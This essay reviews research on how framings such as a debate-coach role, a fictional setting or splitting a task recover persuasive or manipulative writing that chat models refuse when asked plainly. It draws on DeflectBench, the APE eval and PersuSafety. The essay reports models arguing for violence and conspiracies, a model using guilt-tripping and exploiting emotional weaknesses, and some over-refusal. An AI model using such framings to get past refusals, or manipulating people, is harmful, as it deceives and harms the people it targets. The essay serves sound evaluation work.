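# Prompt framings that recover refused persuasive writing from chat models

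## Persuasive writing, refusal and prompt framing

Whether a chat model refuses to write something persuasive often depends on how the user frames the request. A model that refuses to write a personal attack on a debating opponent may write the same attack when asked for it as an example for student debaters. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) found this contrast in two of four models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused plain requests for such attacks at very high rates, but almost never refused when the prompt cast the model as a debate coach. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 rarely refused in either case.

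The two replies seem inconsistent, but it isn't obvious which one is wrong, if either. The attack may be harmful, in which case the model should not have written it just because the user mentioned students. It may be harmless, in which case the model had no good reason to refuse the first user. Or both replies may be defensible, because a teaching purpose is a real reason to expect good use. Choosing between these readings requires some idea of what causes refusals and what counts as harmful persuasion.

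### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which includes sermons, advertisements, campaign speeches, propaganda and novels with deceitful characters. It picks up much of its skill at persuasion there, including how smears work, without being taught separately. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. In instruction training, developers train it further on requests paired with good answers, and usually also on ratings of rival answers, to make the replies people prefer more likely.

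Safety training, which comes later or runs alongside, teaches the model which requests to decline and how. Developers gather requests they want the model to decline and reward it for a refusal, meaning a reply that declines to produce the requested text. They also include harmless requests that resemble the bad ones, because a model trained on too many refusals starts declining harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal.

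Safety training makes some replies less likely without removing the underlying skill, so a model that refuses to write a smear can generally still write one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can never cover every situation, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then misbehave in unfamiliar situations. For instance, a model might learn to decline when a prompt mentions manipulation, when its developers hoped it would learn to recognize manipulation itself.

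### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasive writing means text that aims to change what a reader believes, feels or does, by fair or unfair means. This definition is deliberately broad, and covers both a leaflet urging people to quit smoking and a terrorist group's recruiting pamphlet. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a persuasion attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds.

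Manipulation is persuasion that deceives people, exploits their weaknesses or bypasses their judgment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, contrasts it with rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and offers facts and reasons that the reader can weigh and reject. The study treats deception, or deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. It excludes coercion because coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices.

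*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead describes persuasion and manipulation as overlapping, and puts more weight on concealment. In its account, manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions, or uses emotional framing to move people by something other than the merits of the argument. A letter that openly plays on the reader's guilt is not manipulation if the definition requires concealment, but it may be if bypassing the reader's judgment is enough.

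Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. They hold that the process of manipulation always does some harm, even when it fails, because it disrespects the target's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the target changes a belief or an action in a way that harms them. A model that declines to write a manipulative letter does so before there is any outcome.

Disinformation is false or misleading material spread by someone who knows it is false. A table of invented statistics can be disinformation even though it has no emotional appeal. Incitement urges people to commit violence or another crime, and it can be sincere. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shift public opinion, identified by the conduct of the people behind the text.

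### Hard cases

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that defining manipulation as bypassing rational deliberation is both too broad and too narrow. Under that definition, having an AI guilt-trip someone into donating is manipulation because it targets the person's emotions, as a guilt-inducing charity letter does. But people believe most of what others tell them without any conscious reasoning, and it would be odd to call all of those speakers manipulators. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adds the case of graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which arguably bypass rational decision-making but do not clearly manipulate anyone. Defining manipulation as trickery is too narrow because it excludes charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, although emotional blackmail is among the most manipulative forms of influence.

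*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) draws a finer distinction between influence that operates beyond a person's awareness and influence that stirs an emotion the person is well aware of, even against their considered judgment. The guilt letter fits the second kind, if it fits either. Whether it works against the reader's judgment depends on whether what it describes is true. An accurate description of a famine makes people feel guilty, and many of them would stand by the feeling on reflection. A letter about an invented dying child produces the same feeling without the grounds for it, even if a letter about a real child would use the same words.

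A one-sided but accurate leaflet is an easier case. When readers can see that a campaign printed it, they know to expect one side of the case, so leaving out the other side doesn't mislead them. It does mislead them if the leaflet poses as a neutral guide or omits the one fact that would reverse the meaning of the rest. Akbulut and colleagues used one-sided material of this kind as a baseline for measuring a model's effect. Participants in their control condition read information cards that favoured one option and never spoke to a model.

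When fake accounts push a true claim, the deceit is outside the text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or sway politics while hiding the identity or intentions of the actors. This definition does not require a false claim. In the campaign OpenAI described, ChatGPT accounts originating in Russia promoted a self-described "expert community" in Israel, whose website carried copied academic work under the wrong attributions. Copying a sound paper does not make its contents false. A request for one accurate post does not show a chat model which account will publish it or which other accounts will repeat it.

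Persuasive writing is therefore dual use, meaning that the same output can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Closer reading only partly helps distinguish them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach* acknowledges that its distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice because many ordinary exchanges contain both.

### Framing, splitting and recovery

A plain request asks for the text directly, with no stated role, story or purpose. A framing is the role, purpose or setting that a prompt gives for a writing task, such as saying that the writer is a debate coach or that the speech belongs to a character in a play. Splitting means asking for the parts of a larger project separately, so that no single request shows the whole. Recovery means using a framing or splitting to get usable text that the model refused to write when the user asked plainly.

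A refusal is brittle if it disappears when the request changes in ways that leave the usable text much the same. Suppose a model declines to write a hateful speech, then agrees to write a scene in which a character gets out two broken sentences of it before the crowd shouts him down. This isn't evidence of brittleness, because the scene contains almost nothing a propagandist would want. To show that a refusal is brittle, a researcher has to examine what the model wrote, because a count of refusals can't show whether the usable text stayed much the same.

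Kanke's scoring scheme helps here, because it divides the replies that are not outright refusals:

- *Soft refusal*: the model produces the text but wraps it in disclaimers that undercut it.
- *Labelled compliance*: the model produces the manipulative text and names it as such in the same reply.
- *Clean compliance*: the model produces the text with neither label nor undercutting disclaimer.

A reply can be both soft and labelled. Labelled compliance can still count as recovery because a label above a paragraph is easy to delete. Disclaimers spread through the text are harder to remove.

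These definitions do not imply that the user is lying. A teacher may truthfully say that she is preparing a class on smear tactics, while a campaign worker may type the same sentence as a pretext. If the model knows nothing else about them, it has no basis for treating them differently. OpenAI makes the general point in its account of the Model Spec that the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and seldom knows a user's intent or what will happen to the text afterwards.

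Because the model cannot tell truthful framings from false ones, a developer has to decide how it should answer everyone who would send the same words. That decision depends on who tends to send them and how much damage the dishonest senders could do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who describes himself, names the candidate he favours and asks the model to change his mind. In the recommended reply, the model offers relevant information and general arguments for the other side but declines to tailor the persuasion to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule on targeted persuasion by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

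### Willingness and ability

Kowal and colleagues measured whether models try to persuade, rather than whether they succeed. In their test, one model argues for a statement over several turns with a second model, which plays a sceptical human, and a third model judges whether the latest message tries to persuade. They count attempts because a message that fails with one reader may work on a more vulnerable one, or on a small fraction of a large audience. Many of the models they tested frequently tried to persuade on harmful topics, including incitement and radicalisation, where the researchers say models always refuse to assist directly.

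Akbulut and colleagues measured both willingness and ability in Gemini 3 Pro, through nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. To measure willingness, they counted how often manipulative cues appeared in the model's messages, with and without instructions to use them. To measure ability, they compared changes in participants' beliefs and actions with those in a control group. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed. A refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the unrefused text is, and a recovered text may be unpersuasive.

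The word "persuade" can also cause confusion because a user may ask a model to persuade other people or may try to persuade the model itself, for example by arguing with it until it drops a refusal. Kowal and colleagues study models that persuade people, but they use the second sense when they write that models are "easily persuaded to engage" with harmful topics. Framings come close to persuading the model, since a stated purpose is also a reason for it to comply. But a framing can succeed without the user arguing for anything, and the writing is still meant to persuade its eventual reader.

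### What the published rules allow

Whether a refusal is a mistake depends partly on what the developer wanted. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new edition as based on five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when a user asks it to and should otherwise approach questions objectively. Users and developers can change most of the rules, which are defaults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text "philosophically and practically similar" to the old, with the red lines unchanged. One red line commits OpenAI to not allowing its models to be used for targeted or scaled manipulation. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules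 of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue.

OpenAI turned that commitment into instructions in the October 2025 edition. The model could write political content for a broad audience, such as a persuasive speech for a candidate, whatever the cause. It had to decline material designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group, such as a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. No user could override that rule. The model also had to decline to write recruiting pamphlets for violent extremists, even with a disclaimer attached. It could quote extremist propaganda to explain why it is harmful, as long as it marked the quotation clearly and treated it critically. It could also write otherwise excluded erotica or gore in certain contexts, including artistic ones. OpenAI thus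 meant context to change the answer in some cases, so a model that writes something it first refused, once the request is reframed, may be behaving as intended.

In the same edition of the Spec, the rule against abusing individuals was a default that a user could lift by asking explicitly, provided that no other principle ruled it out. By that standard, a model that declines a plain request for a jibe at a made-up debating opponent is arguably stricter than OpenAI asked it to be, and the reply to the debate coach is closer to what OpenAI asked for. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so it is unsurprising if they are stricter or more lenient than the rule.

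Separate usage policies govern what people may do with the text. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow users to have the model draft speeches, scripts, talking points and slogans for a person to deliver. Users may not generate campaign emails, text messages or social media posts at scale, work out which voter should receive which message, or create fake endorsements or letters from voters. These limits apply to everyone, and OpenAI can restrict the accounts of those who break them. Several of the limits depend on how the text is distributed, which a request for a single slogan need not mention.

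## What models refuse when the request is plain

A framing can recover only text that the model refuses on a plain request, so a researcher needs the plain results to measure how much the framing recovered. Suppose a model completes 95 of 100 harmful writing tasks when they are set inside a piece of fiction. If it also completes 90 of the 100 on a plain request, the fiction recovered at most ten texts. If it refuses 98 on a plain request, the fiction recovered at least 93.

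A recovery rate should therefore count only the tasks that the model refused:

*recovery rate = tasks refused plainly but written under the framing ÷ all tasks refused plainly*

Chance can inflate the share of refused tasks that a framing seems to recover. Chat models pick their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. If it has a 70% chance of refusing each task, it will write about 30% of the refused tasks when it gets the same plain request again. A researcher therefore has to repeat the plain requests too, and credit the framing only with any recovery beyond what repetition achieves.

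### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

Much of the evidence on plain requests comes from the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which Kowal and colleagues built to count attempts at persuasion. It contains 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. One category covers harmless facts, another covers harmless opinions, and a third contains a statement for each side of 50 contested questions. The other three cover conspiracy theories, statements that would weaken human control over AI, and clearly harmful statements that urge physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, the sexual assault of minors or torture. Many chat models would refuse to write the clearly harmful statements, so the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had trained not to refuse, and checked the statements by hand.

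GPT-4o plays a sceptical user who opens the conversation with an opinion and starts with a belief between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. Conversations run for three rounds, and the main results come from the first reply. GPT-4o also judges whether each reply tried to persuade, and GPT-4o-mini checks for refusals. Some replies neither try to persuade nor refuse. Qwen3-32B often answered harmful topics this way, for instance by discussing how investigators catch a type of criminal instead of arguing for the crime.

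Kowal and colleagues tested twelve models from five developers. All of them argued for the harmless statements, and most also argued for nearly everything in the contested, conspiracy and human-control categories. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku, o3 and o4-mini refused some of the contested claims and some of the statements against human control. Those three and Llama 3.1 8B refused some conspiracy theories.

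The clearly harmful statements divided the models much more. o3, o4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 refused nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for about 30%, GPT-4o for more than half, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash for most. Severity doesn't explain which statements the models refused. In one breakdown, GPT-4o argued for 91% of the statements favouring torture but 48% of those favouring mass murder.

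Inspect Evals' *APE* is a separate rebuild of the test in a public collection of AI evaluations. Its contributors ran three of the same models in March 2026, with one reply per statement, and got results close to the original ones.

| Share of statements argued for | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested claims | 99% | 96% | 61% |
| Conspiracy theories | 100% | 79% | 13% |
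| Against human control of AI | 98% | 93% | 20% |
| Clearly harmful | 10% | 3% | 0% |

In a small student project, Begmuratov also found that four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, wrote arguments for 85–100% of the conspiracy theories.

The table shows that a model's refusal rate depends heavily on what the researcher asks for. GPT-4.1 refuses many requests involving clearly harmful statements and almost nothing else. A study that tested framings only on conspiracy theories would therefore find no GPT-4.1 refusals to recover.

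### How far to trust the judge

Three researchers labelled a sample of APE replies, leaving out open refusals because those were too easy to label. GPT-4o agreed with their majority label 84% of the time, and 77% of the time on the clearly harmful topics. The researchers did not always agree with each other, since readers can differ on whether an indirect appeal is an attempt to persuade.

The researchers then had five different models judge the same GPT-4o conversations. The share of clearly harmful topics that counted as attempts ranged from 56% to 65%, depending on the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the user instead of GPT-4o, the range was 57% to 74%, and refusals fell from 28% to 19%. That drop may be chance, since there were only 100 topics. But the choice of simulated user can affect even the tested model's first reply, because the model is responding to an opening objection that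 each simulated user words differently.

The judge is much worse at grading effort. Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade at varying intensities and asked the judge to recover the intensity from the reply. It barely beat chance on a 100-point scale. APE therefore records only whether the model tried to persuade, so a feeble argument for a massacre counts the same as a relentless one. This is enough to measure willingness, but not to decide whether a framing has recovered text of the same quality.

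### Refusing an act and advocating it

In the APE study, GPT-4o was more likely to advocate a crime than to help with it. Kowal and colleagues turned each of 100 clearly harmful statements into a user's request for help with the same act, and GPT-4o refused every request. When asked to persuade someone else to commit these acts, it tried in 59 of the 100 cases. The study's other runs give somewhat different figures for persuasion, but all are well above zero.

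The two tests differ in more than the kind of harm, though. In the persuasion test, the instruction is in the system prompt, which a developer writes before the conversation starts, and the user tends to object to the idea. In the help test, the user announces a plan to commit a crime. GPT-4o may have given the system prompt more authority, or may have reacted to the user's declared intent. A better controlled experiment would have the same user ask for a plan in one message and a speech in another. I expect some of the gap would remain, but the published numbers aren't enough to estimate how much.

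A speech in favour of a crime can do damage by reaching many people, even if it is less dangerous than instructions for the crime. Instructions can give a criminal knowledge he lacks, while he could probably have found the words of a speech himself, but this is a poor reason for a model to refuse only the instructions. The developers' own rules don't support the distinction either. Kowal and colleagues compared the replies with the published policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that the replies plainly broke them. Google's policy, for example, rules out content that incites violence.

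The gap shows that a developer can train a model to refuse to help with an act without getting it to refuse to advocate the same act. It doesn't show that GPT-4o's refusals were brittle, because a user who gets an appeal to commit a crime still doesn't have a plan for it.

### The February 2026 rerun

After the researchers showed an early version of their results to the three companies, the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro produced arguments for physical violence and for the sexual assault of minors about 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions. The researchers take some credit for this improvement, but it was temporary.

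*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) ran APE on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for almost none of the clearly harmful statements, but they refused only 15–20% of the conspiracy theories and of the statements against human control. Gemini 3 Pro argued for about 90% of the clearly harmful statements, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash argued for them much less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

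Gemini 3 Pro's 90% rate was at its low reasoning setting, where the model does less step-by-step working before it answers. At the high setting the rate was about 25%. Perhaps the extra working makes the model more likely to identify what it is about to argue for, but the rerun doesn't test that explanation. Raising the setting isn't a general remedy, since GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero whatever the setting.

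APE's requests are also not entirely plain, because the instruction presents the conversation as a research study and calls for an all-out effort. When the researchers removed both elements, Gemini 3 Pro still argued for 75% of the clearly harmful statements. The wording may therefore have increased compliance a little, but removing both elements at once doesn't show which of them mattered. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused even with the stated research purpose in place, which makes their results more reassuring.

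Google's own testing only partly supports this finding. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when it was only supposed to help a user reach a decision. But outside testers who sent about 75,000 prompts, on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, found a low overall rate of overtly harmful replies. This rate may differ from the 90% figure because the testers had an earlier version of the model and used a different measure. APE counts a calm, sympathetic argument for something terrible as an attempt, while a classifier that looks for overtly harmful language might miss it.

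### Newer models and indirect refusals

OpenAI and Anthropic have released several models since the rerun, and the evidence on those comes from other tests. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed several leading models to argue for conspiracy theories in experiments with 3,996 Americans. GPT-5.2 almost always refused, while other models complied. GPT-5.1 had refused less than a fifth of the conspiracy theories in APE, so OpenAI may have tightened its training between the two releases. The instructions also differed. Costello and colleagues told the models they were allowed to lie, which may have made GPT-5.2 more likely to refuse.

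Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) give the most recent figures, from October, in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. They ran fifteen models through nine published tests of persuasion, some involving honest argument and others manipulation. Most models rarely refused outright. The exceptions were mainly Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and mainly on the manipulative tests. Both refused nearly every round of a game in which the model plays a con artist who talks a target into giving money. Claude Fable 5.1 also refused every round of a game that requires tricking another model into saying a codeword. The codeword game seems harmless, so some of this caution looks like over-refusal.

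Another of the nine tests requires short paragraphs of misleading evidence for a false answer to a factual question. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false answer instead of supporting it. Dementaviciute and colleagues call this an indirect refusal. The combined rate of outright and indirect refusals ranged from 12% for EXAONE 4.0.1 32B, a model from the South Korean company LG, to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1. More capable models tended to refuse more often.

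Indirect refusals also distort measurements of skill. GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on this test, but when it argued for the false answer, the simulated reader accepted that answer 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. A low score on a manipulation test can therefore mean that the model is unwilling, and a framing that changes its willingness could bring out considerable skill.

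That reader was GPT-4.1-mini, and a person might be easier or harder to fool. In two of the other tests, the researchers replaced the simulated listener with a Claude model, and the new model rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is decent agreement, but it doesn't show that either simulated listener reacts as people do.

Newer models are not always stricter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, reports that the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Those requests cover many kinds of harm, so the difference may have nothing to do with persuasion. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service improved the replies. Anthropic also tested how well a variant trained only to be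 helpful could run influence campaigns, and called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

### After the model agrees

These rates all measure how often a model takes on a task. An older test, PersuSafety, also measured how models behaved after accepting. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, assembled 472 persuasion tasks with unethical goals, such as financial scams and the spread of misinformation, at three levels of harm. OpenAI's o1 drafted the tasks, and people removed the implausible ones. Eight models then tried to persuade a target, played by GPT-4o, in conversations of up to 15 turns.

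Human raters counted a response as a refusal only if the model named the ethical problem, declined, and kept declining. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the tasks, while Mistral 7B accepted most of them. Closed models generally refused more than open-weight ones, but the open-weight Qwen2.5 7B refused more than GPT-4o.

For the tasks that a model accepted, Liu and colleagues looked for 15 manipulative tactics, including deceptive information and guilt-tripping, and scored each from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most tasks but used these tactics heavily in the ones it accepted. The researchers conclude that a model's refusals don't predict how it will behave after it accepts a task.

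There are two reasons to be careful with this finding. First, each model's score covers only the tasks it accepted, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet was scored on a smaller and different set of tasks than Mistral 7B. If Claude refused the worst tasks, the remaining set was milder, which makes its heavy use of manipulation even more surprising. If it accepted mainly tasks whose dishonesty was hard to spot, the comparison is less clear. Second, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the automated judge, so it graded its own conversations. A human check found 92.6% of its assessments accurate, which makes a gross error unlikely but doesn't rule out bias for or against one model.

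Liu and colleagues also ran 100 tasks with ethically neutral goals, which give a model little reason to refuse, so the selection problem mostly goes away. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned of the target's emotional weaknesses, without any instruction to exploit them, its average score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28.

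Safety training seems to have mainly affected whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted a request, with little effect on what it wrote after accepting. If training restrained a model throughout a conversation, a framing that avoided a refusal might still produce weak text. All eight models are now old, and GPT-5.6 Sol tends to do nearly the opposite, accepting a task and then correcting the falsehood. A framing that gets such a model to accept may still not produce the requested text.

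### Missing refusals and refusals that give way

Gemini 3 Pro at its low reasoning setting presents a different problem from GPT-5.1. It complied with most plain requests, so a propagandist usually needed no cover story and would have gained very little by splitting the work or setting it in a novel. Developers can fix this by training the model to refuse such requests, as the results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show.

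Brittle refusals are harder to find because a model that has them will still pass a test made up of plain requests. GPT-5.1's near-zero rate on the clearly harmful topics shows that it refuses them under APE's wording, but not whether it would under a different wording. Kanke's test used much milder material, and only two models refused its plain requests, so the debate-coach framing could remove refusals only in those two.

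That does not make the other two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, more robust. A model that never refuses has no brittle refusals, so it would rank among the best if models were compared on brittleness alone. A fair comparison needs both the plain refusal rate and the recovery rate. The right plain refusal rate may also be much lower for an invented debating opponent than for a call to mass murder.

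The way a researcher measures the baseline can also make refusals look more brittle than they are. Suppose a study sent plain requests to Gemini 3 Pro at the high reasoning setting and framed ones at the low setting. The rerun's figures suggest that the model would refuse about 75 of 100 plain requests but only about ten of 100 framed ones, even if the framing had no effect. The framing would then appear to have recovered about 65 texts.

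Indirect refusals cause the reverse error. A researcher who searched GPT-5.6 Sol's paragraphs for refusal phrases would find almost none and conclude that there was nothing to recover. If a framing then led the model to argue for the false answers it had been correcting, the refusal count would stay near zero, even though the user now had a usable paragraph instead of a useless one.

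## Debate practice and teaching

A user can ask for persuasive writing as an exercise or an example for learners. A debater may want a speech for the side she has to argue, and a teacher may want a smear for a class to analyze. In both cases the user implies that only people who know the text's purpose will read or hear it.

### Why the framing is often truthful

Debaters routinely argue for positions they did not choose. In public forum debate, an American school format, the winner of a coin flip picks either a side or the speaking order, according to the National Speech & Debate Association's *Public Forum Debate* (2017). If the winner picks a side, the other team gets the opposite one. WIAA, an American school activities association, makes teams in several other formats switch sides when they meet again in the knockout rounds. A student preparing for such a round has an honest reason to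 ask for the best case for a view she rejects.

Aristotle gave an early defence of this training in *Rhetoric*. He held that speakers should be able to argue both sides of a question so that they can see the facts clearly and answer an opponent who argues unfairly, though they must not make people believe what is wrong. He replied to the objection that the skill could do great harm by saying that the same is true of strength, health, wealth and every other good thing except virtue. But he was defending a skill acquired by practice. A user who gets a finished speech from a chat model hasn't had that practice, so the speech's value as training depends on what the user does with it.

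Others thought the training corrupted students. Rivkin's *Words and Gestures in an Uncrowded Room* quotes Theodore Roosevelt's complaint that it taught a speaker to "talk glibly on the side to which he is assigned", whatever his convictions. Greene and Hicks's *Debating Conviction* recounts how American debate teachers argued over the issue from 1954 to 1966. The national college topic for 1954–55 was whether the United States should recognise communist China. The military academies at West Point and Annapolis refused to debate it, and some critics feared that arguing for recognition would make students more open to communist propaganda. A few years later Richard Murphy objected on ethical grounds, arguing that debate is public speaking and a "public statement is a public commitment", so a tournament should not require students to advocate what they do not believe. Defenders answered that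 a debate is a kind of laboratory where students can safely try out arguments.

Murphy's objection is about the speaker's sincerity, so it has little force against a chat model drafting a speech for someone else. The laboratory defence matters more here because it holds only while the speech stays in a debate setting. A debate judge knows that a coin toss decided the sides, but someone who finds the same speech on a campaign website does not.

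Even debate coaches do not think that practice requires every possible speech. In the essay *The Project and Switch Side Debate*, a coach considers whether a topic about slavery would require students to defend it, and replies that arguing both sides means more than calling one thing good and then bad, since an issue can have more than two sides. If so, a request for a speech in favour of an atrocity is less likely to come from a real debater than one for a speech against the minimum wage.

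People who teach others to recognise bad arguments need examples of them, as do researchers who train software to do the same. *MisSynth* (2025) used fallacies generated by one language model to train others to classify fallacies in health misinformation. The score of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose by more than 35 percentage points. But *Limited Effectiveness of LLM-based Data Augmentation for COVID-19 Misinformation Stance Detection* (2025) had four models write misinformation for a similar purpose and found little or no improvement. Refusal rates ranged from 3.8% to 18.7% across the models.

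Models will usually argue an assigned side on an ordinary topic without being given a special reason. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that models told to support or challenge a statement mostly obeyed, even when the statement concerned a well-established fact. One exception is the small Llama model in *InspireDebate* (2025) that refused to argue for abandoning marriage, which seems to be plain over-refusal. Models may also be more persuasive when the assigned side matches their own view, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found. They refuse much more often when the user asks for an example of unfair argument, which is what DeflectBench tests.

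### How DeflectBench works

DeflectBench covers three ways of deflecting a claim. Whataboutism points to someone else's wrongdoing. An ad hominem attack targets the person who made the claim. A red herring changes the subject. Kanke picked 80 claims to deflect, 20 each from established facts, consensus opinions, contested opinions and falsehoods. They include the facts that Tokyo is the capital of Japan and that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, the opinion that the United States should abolish the Electoral College, and the falsehood that the Earth is flat.

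Each claim went into 15 prompts, which cover seven framings. Four of the framings name a fallacy and come in a version for each of the three:

- a plain request;
- a request from someone who says he is running a political campaign;
- a request from someone who says he wants to manipulate an opponent;
- a request that casts the model as a debate coach preparing examples for students.

A fifth framing defines all three fallacies and lets the model choose. The last two ask the model to dodge the claim without naming any fallacy, and only one of them includes the political campaign.

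Kanke sent every prompt five times to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, and got 23,990 valid replies out of a possible 24,000. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, judged the replies. The judges received the claim and the reply but not the prompt, so a user's mention of students could not lead them to rate an attack more leniently.

| Share of requests refused | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
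|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Stated manipulation | 66.2% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Debate coach | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures for plain requests average over three fallacies that the models treated very differently. GPT-5.5 refused 89.5% of plain requests for an ad hominem attack, 5.5% for a red herring and 3.5% for whataboutism. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 96.5% for an ad hominem attack, 1.5% for a red herring and 14.8% for whataboutism. The coaching framing therefore had few refusals to reduce except those for ad hominem attacks, and neither model refused any of its 400 coached requests for one.

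Chance cannot explain this, because repeating the plain request would have produced an attack about one time in ten from GPT-5.5 and less often from Claude. GPT-5.5 was also consistent. For 92.5% of combinations of claim and prompt, it either refused all five times or never refused.

By contrast, the campaign framing increased refusals. GPT-5.5 wrote whataboutism for almost everyone who asked without giving a reason, but for nobody who claimed to be running a campaign. Claude's results are harder to explain. It refused 78% of requests for whataboutism when the user claimed to be running a campaign, but only 9% when the user said he wanted to manipulate someone, a lower rate than when the user gave no reason.

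GPT-5.5 wrongly favors dishonest users when it refuses a campaign worker who describes his job honestly but writes the text for one who pretends to coach students.

### Framing compared with content

Kanke concludes that a request's structure affects refusal far more than the claim it concerns. The average refusal rate ranged from 19.3% for the least refused claim to 30.3% for the most refused. GPT-5.5's refusal rate went from 0% to 100% when only the framing changed.

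This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the figures for claims average all four models, two of which hardly ever refused. For Claude and GPT-5.5 alone, the spread in refusal rates across claims must be about 22 points. Their average refusal rate was 0.3% under the coaching framing and 92.6% under the campaign framing, so for these two models the framing mattered about four times as much as the claim.

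All 80 claims were also mild, and the models had to deflect them rather than argue for them. Subject matter made a very large difference in the persuasion tests by Kowal and colleagues, which included calls for violence. DeflectBench shows that models barely distinguish between harmless claims, but it gives no reason to expect that a coaching framing would get a model to write a call for mass murder.

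Claude's refusals depended partly on the claim. It refused 54.3% of requests to deflect from established facts and 38.7% of requests to deflect from contested opinions. In eight replies it declined because the claim was true. Kanke calls this pattern the inverse of what a content-only filter would produce. That is debatable, because distracting people from a fact is arguably worse than distracting them from an opinion they could reasonably reject.

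### The four outcomes

Kanke's judges sorted the replies into refusals, soft refusals, labelled compliance and clean compliance. A reply counted as labelled only if it named the fallacy directly before or after producing it. Over all 15 prompts, the models came out as follows:

| Share of replies | Refusal | Soft refusal | Labelled | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 24.6% | 51.2% | 0.3% |
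| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 1.7% | 33.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 3.6% | 19.3% | 79.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 31.4% | 68.9% |

Some rows add up to more than 100% because a reply can be both soft and labelled. Claude and GPT-5.5 refused at similar rates, but GPT-5.5 wrote a fallacy without naming it in one reply out of seven, while Claude almost never did.

Under the coaching framing, each model labelled between 89.2% and 99.1% of its replies. Compared with the plain request, clean text fell from 38% of replies to under 1% for GPT-5.5, from nearly 100% to 12% for DeepSeek, and from nearly 100% to 2% for Grok. Claude wrote almost no clean text under either request. DeepSeek labelled least reliably, leaving 30% of its coached ad hominem attacks clean.

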